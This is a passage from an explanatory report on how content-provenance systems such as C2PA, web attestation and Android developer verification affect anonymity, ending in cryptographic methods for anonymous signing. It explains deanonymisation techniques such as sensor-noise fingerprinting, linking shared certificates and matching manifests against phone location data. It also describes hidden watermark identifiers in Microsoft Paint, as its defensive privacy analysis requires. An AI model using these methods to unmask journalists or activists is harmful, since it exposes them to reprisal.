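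Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits: 90,000 from people whose browsers can attest, 5,000 from people whose browsers cannot, and 5,000 from bots that send no token. With no holdback, 10,000 visits arrive without tokens, and half of them are from bots. With a 5% holdback, another 4,500 visits from people arrive without tokens, so bots account for about a third of the 14,500.

| | No holdback | 5% holdback |
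|---|---|---|
| Visits without a token | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| Share that are bots | 50% | 34% |
| Real visits lost if the shop blocks them all | 5,000 | 9,500 |

Blocking now turns away nearly twice as many of the shop's real visits, which protects people with unusual browsers. But the holdback also makes a missing token weaker evidence of fraud. Wiser acknowledged in the discussion that bad actors could hide in the holdback and that anti-fraud companies had already said they would get less value from a system that had one. Rick Byers, a Chrome engineer, replied that bad actors could equally hide among people whose browsers had never supported attestation. He suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it if the benefits appeared and the harms did not. This was a sensible way to run an experiment, but it also meant that Google could have reduced the main protection for unapproved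 browsers.

By September 2023 Google no longer considered the holdback sufficient. Philipp Pfeiffenberger, one of the proposal's four authors, told a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, that the feedback had made this clear. According to the minutes, W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*, neither browsers nor users had any incentive to maintain a holdback, and users could override it. A person whose browser withholds its token gets a few more puzzles and blocked pages, while the benefit goes to strangers with unusual browsers, so each user would be better off with a browser that always sends one.

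Pfeiffenberger said at the same meeting that Google had stopped exploring WEI for the web. In November it formally dropped the proposal in favour of a narrower experiment limited to web content embedded in Android apps.

In 2022, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which let a device show websites that it is genuine without letting them link its visits. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) praises that privacy but objects that, if the tokens spread, access to the web would depend on buying hardware from a few companies. Mozilla argues that most sites don't need to know what software a visitor runs, only that the visitor is under some limit on the number of requests. Its proposed alternative would tie the limit to anything hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or an established account, and hide from the site which of these the visitor has. The design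 is still a sketch and needs a full security analysis.

### Identity checks for Android developers

Android developers have always had to sign their apps, but for most of the system's history they could use a key they generated themselves, without anyone checking their names. The key acted as a pseudonym, since it showed that an update came from the same developer as the original app. Google is now linking those keys to verified identities.

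In August 2025, Google announced that apps on certified Android devices would have to come from verified developers (Google, 2025). Certified devices are those that ship with Google's own services. The alternative app store F-Droid says they make up over 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). One stated aim in Google's *Android developer verification timeline* is "to remove the cover of anonymity from bad actors". Full verification requires a government identity document and a $25 fee, according to an Ars Technica story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026).

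The campaign Keep Android Open objects that people can no longer write an app and share it with their friends without first seeking Google's approval. It says developers must hand over information including the identifiers of all their apps and evidence that they hold their signing key. Google can use these records to link everything a developer publishes.

Google has made concessions. It originally planned to apply the rule from September 2026 to any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but when the rule took effect there on 30 September, it covered only participating app stores. Students and hobbyists can now open limited accounts without a fee or a government document. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google has raised the cap on these accounts from 20 devices to 50, which is enough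 for a school project but too few for an anonymous messaging app meant for a whole country.

Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, so Keep Android Open overstates the rule when it says Google will irrevocably block people's choice of software. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), the user turns on an option in the developer settings, confirms their identity to the phone, restarts it and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely. Installing from a connected computer with Google's developer tool avoids the wait.

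Google says the delay disrupts scammers who pressure victims into installing malicious apps immediately. This is reasonable, because a scammer on the phone cannot easily keep someone frightened for a day. The same delay applies to people who have a good reason to want an app from an unnamed developer.

As of early December 2026, the rule applies in the four countries. The worldwide rollout begins in January with seven app distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will reach every source of apps over several months. Pogorelec reports that, by Google's figures, registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

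### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Words like "tracking" and "security" tend to obscure the differences among the six cases. Five questions help distinguish them: who holds the key, who can link its uses, whether the owner can decline, what the owner loses by declining, and who can change the rules. "Owner" here means the person whose device, website, app or media file is involved.

| | Who holds the key? | Who can link its uses? | Can the owner decline? | What does declining cost? | Who can change the rules? |
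|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III number | Nobody; it is a readable number | Any website or program that reads it | Yes, but software could undo the choice | Little, as few services relied on it | Intel |
| TCPA and Palladium | The chip | The privacy CA, in the original design | Yes, by leaving the chip off | Any service that demands attestation | The industry group, Microsoft, and each service |
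| Printer dots | Nobody; the printer adds its number | Anyone who can decode the dots | Usually not | Finding another printer, or masking the dots | Manufacturers, apparently with governments |
| Web certificates | The website | Anyone, by domain | Yes | A browser warning | Browser makers and certificate authorities |
| Web Environment Integrity | The attester | Nobody at scale, if the design worked | Yes | Possibly the website itself | Google, attesters and each website |
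| Android verification | The developer | Google | Yes | Most users, who would face a 24-hour wait | Google |
| C2PA | Usually the maker of the tool | Anyone, by certificate; the issuer may know more | Depends on the tool | Little, while most files are unsigned | C2PA, through its standard and trust list, and platforms |

Holding one's own signing key does very little to guarantee anonymity. Android developers keep their own keys, but Google can still connect all their apps to a verified identity. Tulip Image users hold no key, so the signature contains no information about them.

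Unlinkability also does not guarantee the freedom to decline. WEI's designers tried hard to prevent tracking, but critics still rejected the plan because websites could have punished people for opting out. A perfectly anonymous signature would face the same objection if everyone had to produce one.

The consequences of declining deserve the most attention, because they can get worse while the formal right to decline stays the same. A website without encryption faced no visible penalty in 2015, but three years later Chrome was warning its visitors. The party that makes declining harder is often not the one that wrote the standard. Under WEI, browsers without attestation were supposed to keep working, but each website would have decided whether to let them.

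Intel and Google backed down where customers or other companies could refuse to go along. The printer manufacturers met little resistance for 20 years because hardly anyone knew about the dots, and Google can continue on Android because it decides which devices to certify. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they give little reason to expect that good privacy engineering alone will decide how C2PA turns out.

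### Gates and labels

Much of the argument against attestation doesn't apply to media files. A website that demands attestation uses it to decide whether to let a visitor in, while a provenance record informs readers, who can look at the picture whether or not it has one. Someone who declines to sign a photograph may lose some credibility but isn't denied access.

Attestation also has to cover more of the owner's machine than signed provenance does. The Educated Guesswork blog post *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argues that a site could use WEI to stop cheating in games only if the attestation showed that the browser, its add-ons and probably the operating system were unmodified. A C2PA manifest describes the history of one file, and people can still edit that file with any program, though doing so leaves a gap in the record. Signing cameras are an exception,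 because owners who could alter a camera's software could make it sign a fake. The manufacturer therefore has the same reason to lock owners out as the film studios had with Palladium.

A media file's manifest is riskier than a WEI token in one respect, because it travels with the file and strangers may still be reading it years later, whereas a token would have gone to one website for one request. Printer dots are therefore a closer comparison than WEI, and the hidden identifier in Microsoft Paint, described in the next section, is closer still.

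The difference between informing and gating disappears if platforms make provenance a condition of distribution. A social network could refuse unsigned uploads, show them to fewer people or put a warning on them. A photographer without a manifest would then be in the same position as a visitor with an unapproved browser, even with no change to the C2PA standard. The threat to anonymity would depend on which signatures the platform accepted. The photographer could comply without giving a name, like the owner of the anonymous blog, if the signature of any common editing program were enough, but not if the platform required a verified identity.

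With a holdback, signing tools would leave a random share of files unsigned, so platforms could not treat every unsigned file as suspicious without hurting ordinary users. But Pfeiffenberger's point about incentives applies even more strongly to media. A photographer with an exceptional picture won't want it to lose its record at random, and could sign it again with another program. For now, platforms that strip manifests from uploads accidentally have a similar effect to a holdback. As they fix this, readers will get better information, but people who can't safely sign will have fewer unsigned files to hide among.

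## How signed and marked files can reveal who made them

An observer can sometimes identify who made a signed file even though nobody chose to put a name on it. Some methods need only the file, while others depend on records that someone else holds, such as a repository's copy of the manifest or an AI company's account log.

| Where the clue is | Clue | Who can use it | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
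| In the file | Identity assertion | Anyone with the file | A manifest viewer |
| In the file | Device, place and time | Anyone with the file | Something to compare, such as sales records or a staff rota |
| In the file | Reused certificate | Anyone with the file | Another file with the same certificate and a known maker |
| In the file | Patterns across files | Anyone who can gather many manifests | A reason to think the files share a maker, and data on people's movements |
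| Elsewhere | Manifest repository | Its operator, and anyone allowed to search it | The file, its fingerprint or its watermark identifier |
| Elsewhere | Account log | The company that keeps it, and anyone who can compel or hack the company | Something that ties the file to an entry in the log |
| Elsewhere | Watermark identifier | Whoever issued it, and anyone who can get the issuer's records | A record of who received it |
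| Elsewhere | Signing and checking requests | Operators of the servers involved | Their own logs |

### Names and details in the manifest

The most direct clue is a name. CAWG's identity assertion is optional, but a software company can ship a program that adds the user's name to every file until the user turns this off.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) includes a case like this among seven fictional scenarios in which provenance records harm the people who make or handle media. About thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

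Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length the case of a documentary filmmaker whose foreign distributors require C2PA-enabled software. When she installs the program, it prompts her for her name, email address and country, and by default it attaches her account details to every file she exports. The switch that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened, and it is worded for people who know the C2PA specifications.

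For most of a year this does her no harm. Then she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the manifest still contains her name, which anyone who later obtains the file can read.

This case shows that C2PA's rules would permit such a default, but not that many programs have one. An early version of the specification listed giving people control over their identity information among C2PA's design goals, but that goal doesn't bind the company that creates the export menu. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, told Fortune (*Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes*, 2025) that many people think of C2PA as a labelling system and don't realise how much identifying information a file might contain.

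C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* separates "created" assertions, which the signing tool makes, from "gathered" ones, which usually come from elsewhere and aren't attributed to the tool. This distinction helps readers decide how much to trust a name, but it doesn't hide the identity of the person named, because readers can see both kinds of assertion equally well.

Device details identify a file's creator less directly. In their September 2025 review of the standard, the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Pam Dixon note that assertions can include the make and model of a camera and its lens, the editing software, and the time and place of capture. A popular camera model only slightly narrows the set of possible creators. A serial number identifies one camera, and a receipt, repair record or older photograph may connect that camera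 to its owner.

Photographers faced this risk before C2PA, since ordinary photo metadata can also include the camera's serial number. The website Stolen Camera Finder uses those numbers to help people search for lost cameras. But a photographer can plausibly say that ordinary metadata is wrong or forged, which is harder to say about details the camera signed.

C2PA lets an editor redact some assertions, for example to remove a location before publication, but forbids redacting others, including the list of actions. Redaction does not affect copies that people already have, and C2PA acknowledges in its harms modelling that redacted information "may still be accessible".

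### One certificate on two photographs

Suppose Mara, the photographer in the guessing game, posts a signed landscape under her own name. A month later she anonymously posts a picture of police beating a protester. She has removed the location and the camera's serial number, but her camera signed both pictures with the same certificate. Anyone who compares the two manifests will see the same public key and can link the anonymous picture to Mara without getting a warrant or breaking any cryptography.

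The order in which Mara posts the pictures makes no difference. She could post the protest picture first, stay anonymous for years, and then be identified when she posted a landscape.

Paquin points out that putting a more private credential in an identity assertion wouldn't solve Mara's problem, because the ordinary signature and its certificate would still accompany it. Her camera could use a new certificate for each picture, which the next section examines.

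Users of Tulip Image are better hidden, because every user's pictures carry Tulip Labs' certificate, which reveals only the product. Even that may reveal too much if few people use the product. In another of WITNESS's constructed scenarios, a human rights organisation films evidence of war crimes and keeps its name out of the files to protect its staff. In safer regions, it publishes under its own name with the same software, so its public archive shows which tool it uses.

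The conflict footage goes to a monitoring body and becomes part of a semi-public record. By then, other services have indexed many manifests and made them searchable by tool. A state that already knows the organisation works in the area can search for the tool's signature and find the organisation's archive.

The strength of this clue depends on how many others use the tool. Suppose 60 organisations could have shot the footage. If only two of them use that software, the uncertainty about who did falls from about 5.9 bits (log₂ 60) to one bit. If 40 of them use it, it falls only to 5.3 bits. A group in danger is therefore safer with widely used software, even if a specialist tool offers more privacy settings.

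A photographer who changes certificates, or signs nothing at all, can still leave a trace through the camera's sensor. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. If *L* is the light that reaches a pixel, the recorded brightness is roughly

I = L(1 + K) + random noise

where *K* is a small quirk of that pixel that stays much the same from one picture to the next. An analyst filters out the visible scene from a set of pictures, leaving a noise pattern *W* for each. The random noise tends to cancel out when the analyst combines them, but the quirks do not:

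estimated K = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

The analyst then tests whether the noise in an anonymous picture matches this pattern. In 2009 Miroslav Goljan, Jessica Fridrich and Tomáš Filler tested the method on over a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras. It missed about 2.4% of true matches and produced a false match in about one in 42,000 comparisons.

The analyst needs either the camera or a few dozen pictures known to come from it. The heavy processing in recent phones makes results less reliable, and the method can't identify the user of an AI generator, because the generator has no sensor. But if a photographer has a large public portfolio, the method can still link their pictures even when the signatures are private.

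### Patterns across many files

A collection of manifests can reveal sensitive information even when no single file contains any, so an editor who checks manifests one at a time can miss it. WITNESS gives the example of a government that scrapes a manifest store to map an activist photographer's movements over several months.

The government first needs a reason to treat the files as one person's work, such as a shared certificate or a pseudonym. It also needs something to compare them with. Suppose it has phone location records for a city of *N* people, and that each picture's time and place fit the phones of a fraction *f* of them. If people moved about independently, the expected number of people who fitted all *k* pictures by chance would be

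N × fᵏ

If there are a million people and *f* is 1%, one picture narrows the list to 10,000 people, two narrow it to 100, and three narrow it to about one person besides the photographer. In reality the list shrinks more slowly, because other photographers and activists go to the same protests.

Rounding the coordinates or the time increases *f*, so each picture reveals less. If the hour and street give an *f* of 1%, the date and district might give 20%, and narrowing a million people to one would then take about nine pictures. This is a real improvement for someone who publishes occasionally, but rounding helps less if the picture itself shows the place and time, for example on a street sign and a clock.

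### Copies and look-ups on other people's servers

A manifest repository can restore records that somebody removed on purpose as well as those lost by accident. If Mara's software deposits the full manifest when she takes a picture, and she later deletes the location before publishing, a stranger may be able to compute the picture's fingerprint, search the repository and retrieve the original location. To prevent this, the software would have to wait until she had finished editing and then ask her which version to deposit, if any.

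Deleting the repository's copy may not be enough, because aggregators can copy manifests from a repository or collect them from published files, and the photographer may not know who has done so. A repository's operator can usually see more than visitors can, including who deposited each manifest and when.

Signing creates records of its own. To get a time-stamp, Mara's camera or computer normally sends a hash to a time-stamp authority, which doesn't see the picture. The authority signs a reply that contains a serial number, and the reply goes into the manifest. If the picture later becomes public, the authority can use the serial number to look up the network address the request came from. Sending the request through the camera maker's server would hide Mara's address from the authority, but the camera maker would see it instead. Depositing a manifest or checking whether a certificate is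 still valid can leave similar records.

People who only view a file can also reveal information about themselves. If a checking tool has to contact a remote server, the server can log the viewer's network address, approximate location and the time of the check, along with which file was checked. WITNESS says the C2PA specifications include no way for people to consent to or refuse this logging, and no requirement to tell them about it.

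This could matter most before publication. Suppose a source sends a newsroom a signed video from inside a ministry, and an editor looks up its manifest to check that it is genuine. The repository's log then shows that somebody at the newsroom had the video three days before it appeared. An investigator who obtains the log learns when the leak happened and can compare that date with the source's emails. The editor could avoid this by checking the embedded manifest with a tool on the newsroom's own computer, if nobody has removed the manifest.

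Account logs can identify the customer who made a file, but an investigator first has to find the right entry. A prompt in the manifest might be enough, or the time of creation if few people were using the service, but a unique number in the picture is much better.

### The identifier in Microsoft Paint

Xusheng Li, a software engineer, found such a number in 2026 while looking into how Microsoft Paint generates images. *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) describes a component called Watermarker.dll. Paint has an optional setting that puts a small Copilot logo on AI-generated pictures, which could explain the name, but the component was 1.67 megabytes and seemed too large for that alone. Li asked an AI model to analyse it and found a second function, which alters the pixels invisibly.

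On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, Paint can generate a picture on the device, but it must first send the prompt and chosen style to a Microsoft server that screens them for harmful content. According to CyberInsider's summary of Li's findings, the server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the prompt and a separate watermark identifier. The watermark identifier is a GUID, a 16-byte number that is extremely unlikely to match another by accident. The server issues a new one for each request.

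After the PC generates the picture, Paint hides this message in it:

0x4c ‖ 16-byte identifier ‖ (sum of the identifier's bytes mod 256)

The message has 144 bits. Its first byte is always the same and its last is a checksum, so a decoder can distinguish a real message from noise. Random data would pass both tests about once in 65,536 tries. The encoder places each bit in the picture at least three times. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that in a test on a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the encoder changed 193,376 pixels, or 74% of them. The changes are meant to be too small to see.

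Paint also writes the same identifier into the picture's C2PA manifest, so someone with the original file can read it without decoding the pixels. Someone with a copy that has lost its metadata may still be able to recover the identifier from the pixels.

Turning off the Copilot logo doesn't turn off the hidden mark. If the marking step fails, Paint treats the generation as an error. Microsoft's Photos app uses the same mechanism but returns the picture even if marking fails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

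This evidence establishes that a Microsoft server issues the identifier and that Paint puts it in the file. To link identifiers to names, Microsoft would also have to keep a record of which account or device requested each one, and nobody outside the company has shown that it does.

The inference is still reasonable. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* tells users that they must sign in and that the company collects device and user identifiers along with their prompts "to facilitate abuse prevention and monitoring". Microsoft's *Use Cocreator in Paint* gives the same notice for pictures generated on the user's own PC. The company therefore has the account details and the prompt, and it issues the watermark identifier in response. It could link the identifier to the account just by storing them together. Someone whose safety depends on anonymity should assume that Microsoft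 keeps such a record, but a court should ask for the log instead of relying on that assumption.

According to CyberInsider, Paint's identifier appears to be unique to one generation and not a permanent label for a person or device, so Office Watch goes too far in calling it a "per user tracking tag". Two Paint pictures look unrelated to the public, unlike two pages with the same printer's tracking dots. Microsoft, however, can link consecutive prompts even without looking at the account, because Paint sends the previous prompt's identifier with the next request.

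One fixed mark shared by every Paint picture would be enough to identify AI-made pictures, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to say that the mark is there merely for that purpose. A unique number does have an innocent use, because it could help a checking tool find the right manifest after a platform has stripped the file. But Paint could generate a random number on the PC for that. This alone wouldn't keep the number from Microsoft, because Paint also sends the finished picture to the company for signing, according to Office Watch, and Microsoft could record the number then. Microsoft says it doesn't store the pictures.

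Neither CyberInsider nor Tom's Hardware reported a response from Microsoft. Microsoft had already told users about the content filter and the C2PA manifest, but its Image Creator page doesn't mention that the filtering service issues a number that ends up in the pixels. Office Watch asks Microsoft to state how long it keeps any link between prompts and identifiers, and who can search it. The answer matters to investigators. CyberInsider notes a recent case in which other identifiers held by Microsoft helped them connect online activity to a particular Windows device.

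### Marks meant for investigators

In 2024 Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues at Duke University proposed that an AI service assign each registered user a different watermark and embed it in everything that user generates. If a harmful picture turned up, the service could extract the watermark and find the account whose watermark matches most closely. The aim is to help AI companies and the police trace people behind disinformation and other abuse.

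The service can trace a picture with such a mark to a user with only a list of users and their marks, even if the picture has no manifest and no matching entry in a log of individual generations. This would help the victim of a sexual deepfake whose only evidence is a screenshot, as long as the mark survived in the screenshot.

The service also has to avoid accusing the wrong person. Decoders make mistakes, so the service must accept a mark that differs from a user's in a few bits. Suppose each mark has *n* bits and the service allows up to *e* errors. If an unrelated picture produces random bits, the chance that it will match one particular user is

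p = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, e)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* bits. With *N* users, the chance that it will match somebody is about *Np*, as long as that number is small.

For a 48-bit mark with up to 6 errors, the chance *p* that an unmarked picture matches a given user's mark is about 5 in 100 million. A service with a million users would therefore have a 5% chance of matching each unmarked picture it checked to an innocent user. Extending the mark to 128 bits and allowing 16 errors, the same proportion, reduces that 5% chance to less than one in a trillion. Real decoders don't produce perfectly random bits, so a company would have to test its error rate before anyone relied on a match.

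Long marks are feasible. *InvisMark*, a paper on a watermark that shares its name with the algorithm listed in Paint's manifest, reports embedding 256 bits in a picture. Its decoder read over 97% of the bits correctly after various alterations. If the rate were exactly 97% and errors were independent, the decoder would recover a complete 128-bit identifier only 2% of the time (0.97¹²⁸). The paper therefore combines identifiers with error correction, which uses extra bits to repair mistakes.

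People who ran early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion at home could remove its watermark, because the software added it in a separate step that anyone could delete from the code. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria published Stable Signature, which adjusts the part of the model that produces the final pixels so that every picture comes out marked. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy of the model and later work out whose copy made a picture.

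This can identify people only if the developer knows who received each copy. Anyone can now download many open models without giving a name, and that would have to end. A recipient who passed a copy to a friend could also be blamed for the friend's pictures.

Designers can limit the damage to privacy. The mark can be a random number that means nothing without the company's list, and the company can encrypt the list and delete old entries. It can also split the decryption key with an independent body, so that neither can look anyone up alone, and the two can agree to look someone up only after a court has examined a particular picture. These safeguards make misuse by a single employee much harder, but they can't stop a government that controls both the court and the independent body. They also fail if someone copies the list before they apply.

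Anyone who can decode a per-user mark can also tell which pictures came from the same user, even without the list. Paint's changing identifier avoids this problem. Encrypting the user's number together with fresh random data for each picture would hide the link from the public, but would make the mark longer.

### Risks that C2PA and its critics both describe

WITNESS groups the ways provenance could cause harm into regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures. The filmmaker's export setting is an implementation failure, and a software company could fix it by leaving names out unless users add them and showing users what each file contains before export.

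Regulatory misuse is harder to fix. In one scenario, a government passes an "anti-disinformation" law and uses the required provenance data to trace a reporter who exposed official wrongdoing. In another, a local newsroom works through a foreign partner to hide its involvement in an investigation, but the provenance records reveal it. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* describes two more. In one, a government traces an online creator who criticized it. In the other, a person is refused a role in verifying content because the government dislikes their views.

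WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator that requires C2PA-compliant records without understanding what information they can contain. WITNESS had also warned earlier of a law making journalists identify themselves. Such a law would need no change to the C2PA specifications, and the system could not distinguish identity assertions made under it from legitimate ones, such as those of a news agency that wants its name on its pictures.

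The scenarios can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it happens. Some also rely on searchable indexes of manifests, whose coverage depends on how widely people adopt the standard.

Between October 2023 and June 2025, Kaye and Dixon examined C2PA's specifications for the World Privacy Forum, followed public discussions among its developers and interviewed people who had worked with it. They found that C2PA asks companies to let creators opt in, but that products could override the standard's privacy guidance. They also found that some users want creators' identities always attached to their work, while others don't want to be identified. The review did not cover C2PA's conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, so it can't show whether that programme has made companies more careful.

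C2PA had reached some of the same conclusions. A task force assessed possible harms by severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact. C2PA states in the resulting document that tools built on its standard "may result in human rights violations".

These sources are less independent than their agreement suggests. WITNESS is a member of C2PA, whose task force drew on WITNESS's earlier work. Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Jacobo Castellanos*, lists Castellanos, the lead author of the 2026 WITNESS report, as a co-chair of C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force. Some of the World Privacy Forum's strongest warnings also quote C2PA's document. Still, C2PA has an interest in seeing its standard adopted, so its own admissions are hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

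WITNESS calls for "red lines" and governance mechanisms now, before harm occurs. Castellanos said at the report's launch in Geneva that governance innovation may be the most powerful tool available, and the one people spend the least time on. The institutions to carry it out do not fully exist yet. In the meantime, a software company can leave the filmmaker's name out of her files by default, but it can't protect her from a law that requires her to include it.

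## Cryptographic ways to sign without being identified

Mara's camera exposed her because it signed a landscape and a protest picture with the same certificate. Cryptographers know several ways to prevent this, which differ mainly in whom they hide her from. Hiding her from strangers is fairly easy, but hiding her from the certificate issuer is harder because it knows who or what it certified.

### Signing under a pseudonym

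The simplest method needs no certificate authority. Mara's software generates a key pair, writes a certificate that pairs the public key with any label she likes, and signs the certificate with the private key. She then signs every picture with the same private key. C2PA's format allows this, although verification tools won't mark the signer as trusted.

Readers have to get the certificate from somewhere else. Paquin suggests the signer's own website, which would show that the owner of a certain domain signed the picture. This suits the Banksy-style artist but not a news agency's photographer, because a self-signed certificate can't prove that the signer belongs to an organization. Mara could make a new certificate for each picture so that a shared certificate wouldn't link them, but then readers would learn from the signature only that somebody had signed the file.

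### A new certificate for every photograph

An authority can instead certify a fresh key for each picture. The public then can't link a signer's pictures to each other, but can still see that a trusted authority approved the signer. In *C2PA Signer Privacy*, an earlier draft of the same work, Paquin expected this to be hard to deploy because it complicates key management. Google has since done it on the Pixel 10 phone.

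*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes a design in which the phone's Titan M2 security chip generates a signing key and keeps it inside, so that other software can't copy it. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority along with a hardware attestation. The attestation shows that the chip created the key and that the phone is genuine and started up in a certified version of Android. It also shows how recent the phone's security patches are and which app asked for the key. If these checks pass, the authority issues a certificate. The camera app signs one picture with the key and never uses it again.

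Lynch and Hanna say Google rejected the more common way to stop fraudulent requests, making people log in, because it would have created a record linking people to their certificates. Attestation instead lets the authority check what is requesting a certificate without identifying the user. The authority also has a strict rule against logging information, such as network addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.

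The phone makes its own time-stamps. It keeps a trusted clock in a secure area, separate from the clock the user can change, and synchronises it when online. The clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. Google built this for people who take pictures far from a signal, but it also helps privacy, because the phone doesn't have to contact an outside time-stamp authority that could log its address.

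### Can Google link the pictures?

Lynch and Hanna say that people can use Content Credentials on the Pixel 10 without fear that anyone, including Google, could use the credentials to link their images. This is true for strangers, who cannot tell from two certificates whether they came from the same phone, because the keys are independent of each other. Sensor noise or a familiar street could still link the pictures.

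The claim about Google is weaker. Google's certificate authority receives every public key before certifying it, and that key later appears in the published picture's manifest. Each request also reveals a network address and a time. A phone that can sign offline must already hold unused certificates, so it probably requests them in batches, and every certificate in a batch belongs to the same phone. If Google kept a table of keys, addresses and batches, it could look up any published Pixel photograph and find others from the same phone.

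Google says it doesn't keep such records, but the cryptography doesn't prevent it from doing so. In the guessing game with Mara and Ben, a stranger's advantage is close to zero, and so is the issuer's if it keeps no records. With a full log, the issuer's advantage is 1/2, the maximum. A court order, a change of policy or a careless engineer could start the logging without the phone's owner noticing.

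Paquin's comparison rates one-use certificates the same way, and *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the same weakness in the privacy CA from the trusted-computing dispute.

The no-logging rule is still useful, because a government that demands last year's records gets nothing if Google never made them. But Lynch and Hanna should have said that Google doesn't link the pictures, not that it can't. Many Pixel owners also back up their pictures to Google Photos, which gives Google the picture and the account together, regardless of what the certificate contains.

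Issuing so many certificates is a big job, but a feasible one. If 10 million phones each take 10 pictures a day, the authority has to issue:

10,000,000 × 10 = 100 million certificates a day

100,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 1,157 certificates a second

100,000,000 × 365 = 36.5 billion certificates a year

For comparison, Let's Encrypt was issuing roughly 10 million certificates a day for websites in late 2025. The load on each phone is small, since someone leaving for two weeks without a signal would need 140 certificates.

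The volume wouldn't prevent logging either. A hash of the key, an address and a time would fit in 100 bytes per certificate. At that size, a complete log would grow by 10 gigabytes a day, and a full year's log, at 3.65 terabytes, would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

The no-logging rule also has a drawback. If somebody finds a way to make one phone sign fakes, Google would need to know which certificates that phone had received to cancel them all, and the rule exists to prevent that kind of record.

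### Proving that you know a secret

To hide the signer from the issuer, a signature must contain nothing that the issuer could recognise. The remaining methods do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier (whoever checks the proof) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Camenisch builds up to the larger proofs from a small one by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, in which the prover shows that they know the secret exponent *x* of a public number *y* = *gˣ*.

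A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Let *g* = 2 and let Mara's secret be *x* = 7, so *y* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Anyone could find *x* here by trying every possibility, but no ordinary computer can do so when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

1. Mara picks a random number, *r* = 5, and sends *t* = 2⁵ mod 23 = 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. Mara answers *s* = *r* − *cx* = 5 − 21 = −16, which counts as 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
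4. The verifier checks that *gˢyᶜ* = *t*. Here 2⁶ × 13³ mod 23 is indeed 9.

The answer doesn't reveal *x*, because the random *r* masks it. Someone who doesn't know *x* could guess one challenge in advance and prepare an answer to it, but anyone able to answer two different challenges for the same *t* could calculate *x* from the answers.

To turn this into a signature, Mara's software replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash:

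c = H(g ‖ y ‖ t ‖ m)

Here *m* is the message, such as the claim in a picture's manifest. Changing *m* changes the challenge and breaks the proof, so nobody can move the proof to another picture.

This signature would still identify Mara, because *y* is the same every time. To sign anonymously, she has to prove that she knows a secret and holds an issuer's signature on it, without revealing the secret or the issuer's signature.

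### Group signatures and the opener

With a group signature, readers use one public key to check signatures from every member of a group. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991. At a news agency with 500 photographers, for example, each photographer's camera could pick a secret, and the agency would issue a membership certificate for it. When Mara, one of the photographers, signs a picture, her camera encrypts her identity so that only a designated party, the opener, can read it. The camera then proves in zero knowledge that she holds a valid membership certificate and that the encrypted identity matches it.

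Readers learn that a member signed, but not which one. Each of Mara's signatures contains her encrypted identity and a proof that the identity is hers. Without the proof, she could encrypt a colleague's name. The encryption uses fresh random numbers each time, so two of her signatures look unrelated, but the opener can decrypt the identity in any of them. Camenisch describes how to add this ability to an anonymous credential, so that a third party can identify someone who misuses it.

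Group signatures provide traceable anonymity because each one carries an encrypted copy of the signer's identity. These copies stay with the published pictures, whereas a company can delete its log of who signed what. Anyone who gets the opening key, even ten years from now, can identify the maker of every picture the group has published.

### Direct anonymous attestation

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in 2004 as a replacement for the privacy CA. It resembles a group signature without an opener, so nobody holds a key that reveals the signer.

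The issuer publishes the numbers *n*, *R*, *S* and *Z*, where *n* is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows. A chip then joins the group in three steps, slightly simplified here:

1. The chip picks a secret *f* and a random number *v₁*, and sends the issuer *U* = *Rᶠ* · *S*^*v₁* mod *n*. The random number hides *f*.
2. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine, using its permanent endorsement key. It then picks a prime *e* and a number *v₂*, and returns them with *A* = (*Z* / (*U* · *S*^*v₂*))^(1/*e*) mod *n*. Taking that root requires the two secret primes.
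3. The chip and the computer around it store *A*, *e* and *v* = *v₁* + *v₂*, which together form the issuer's signature on *f*.

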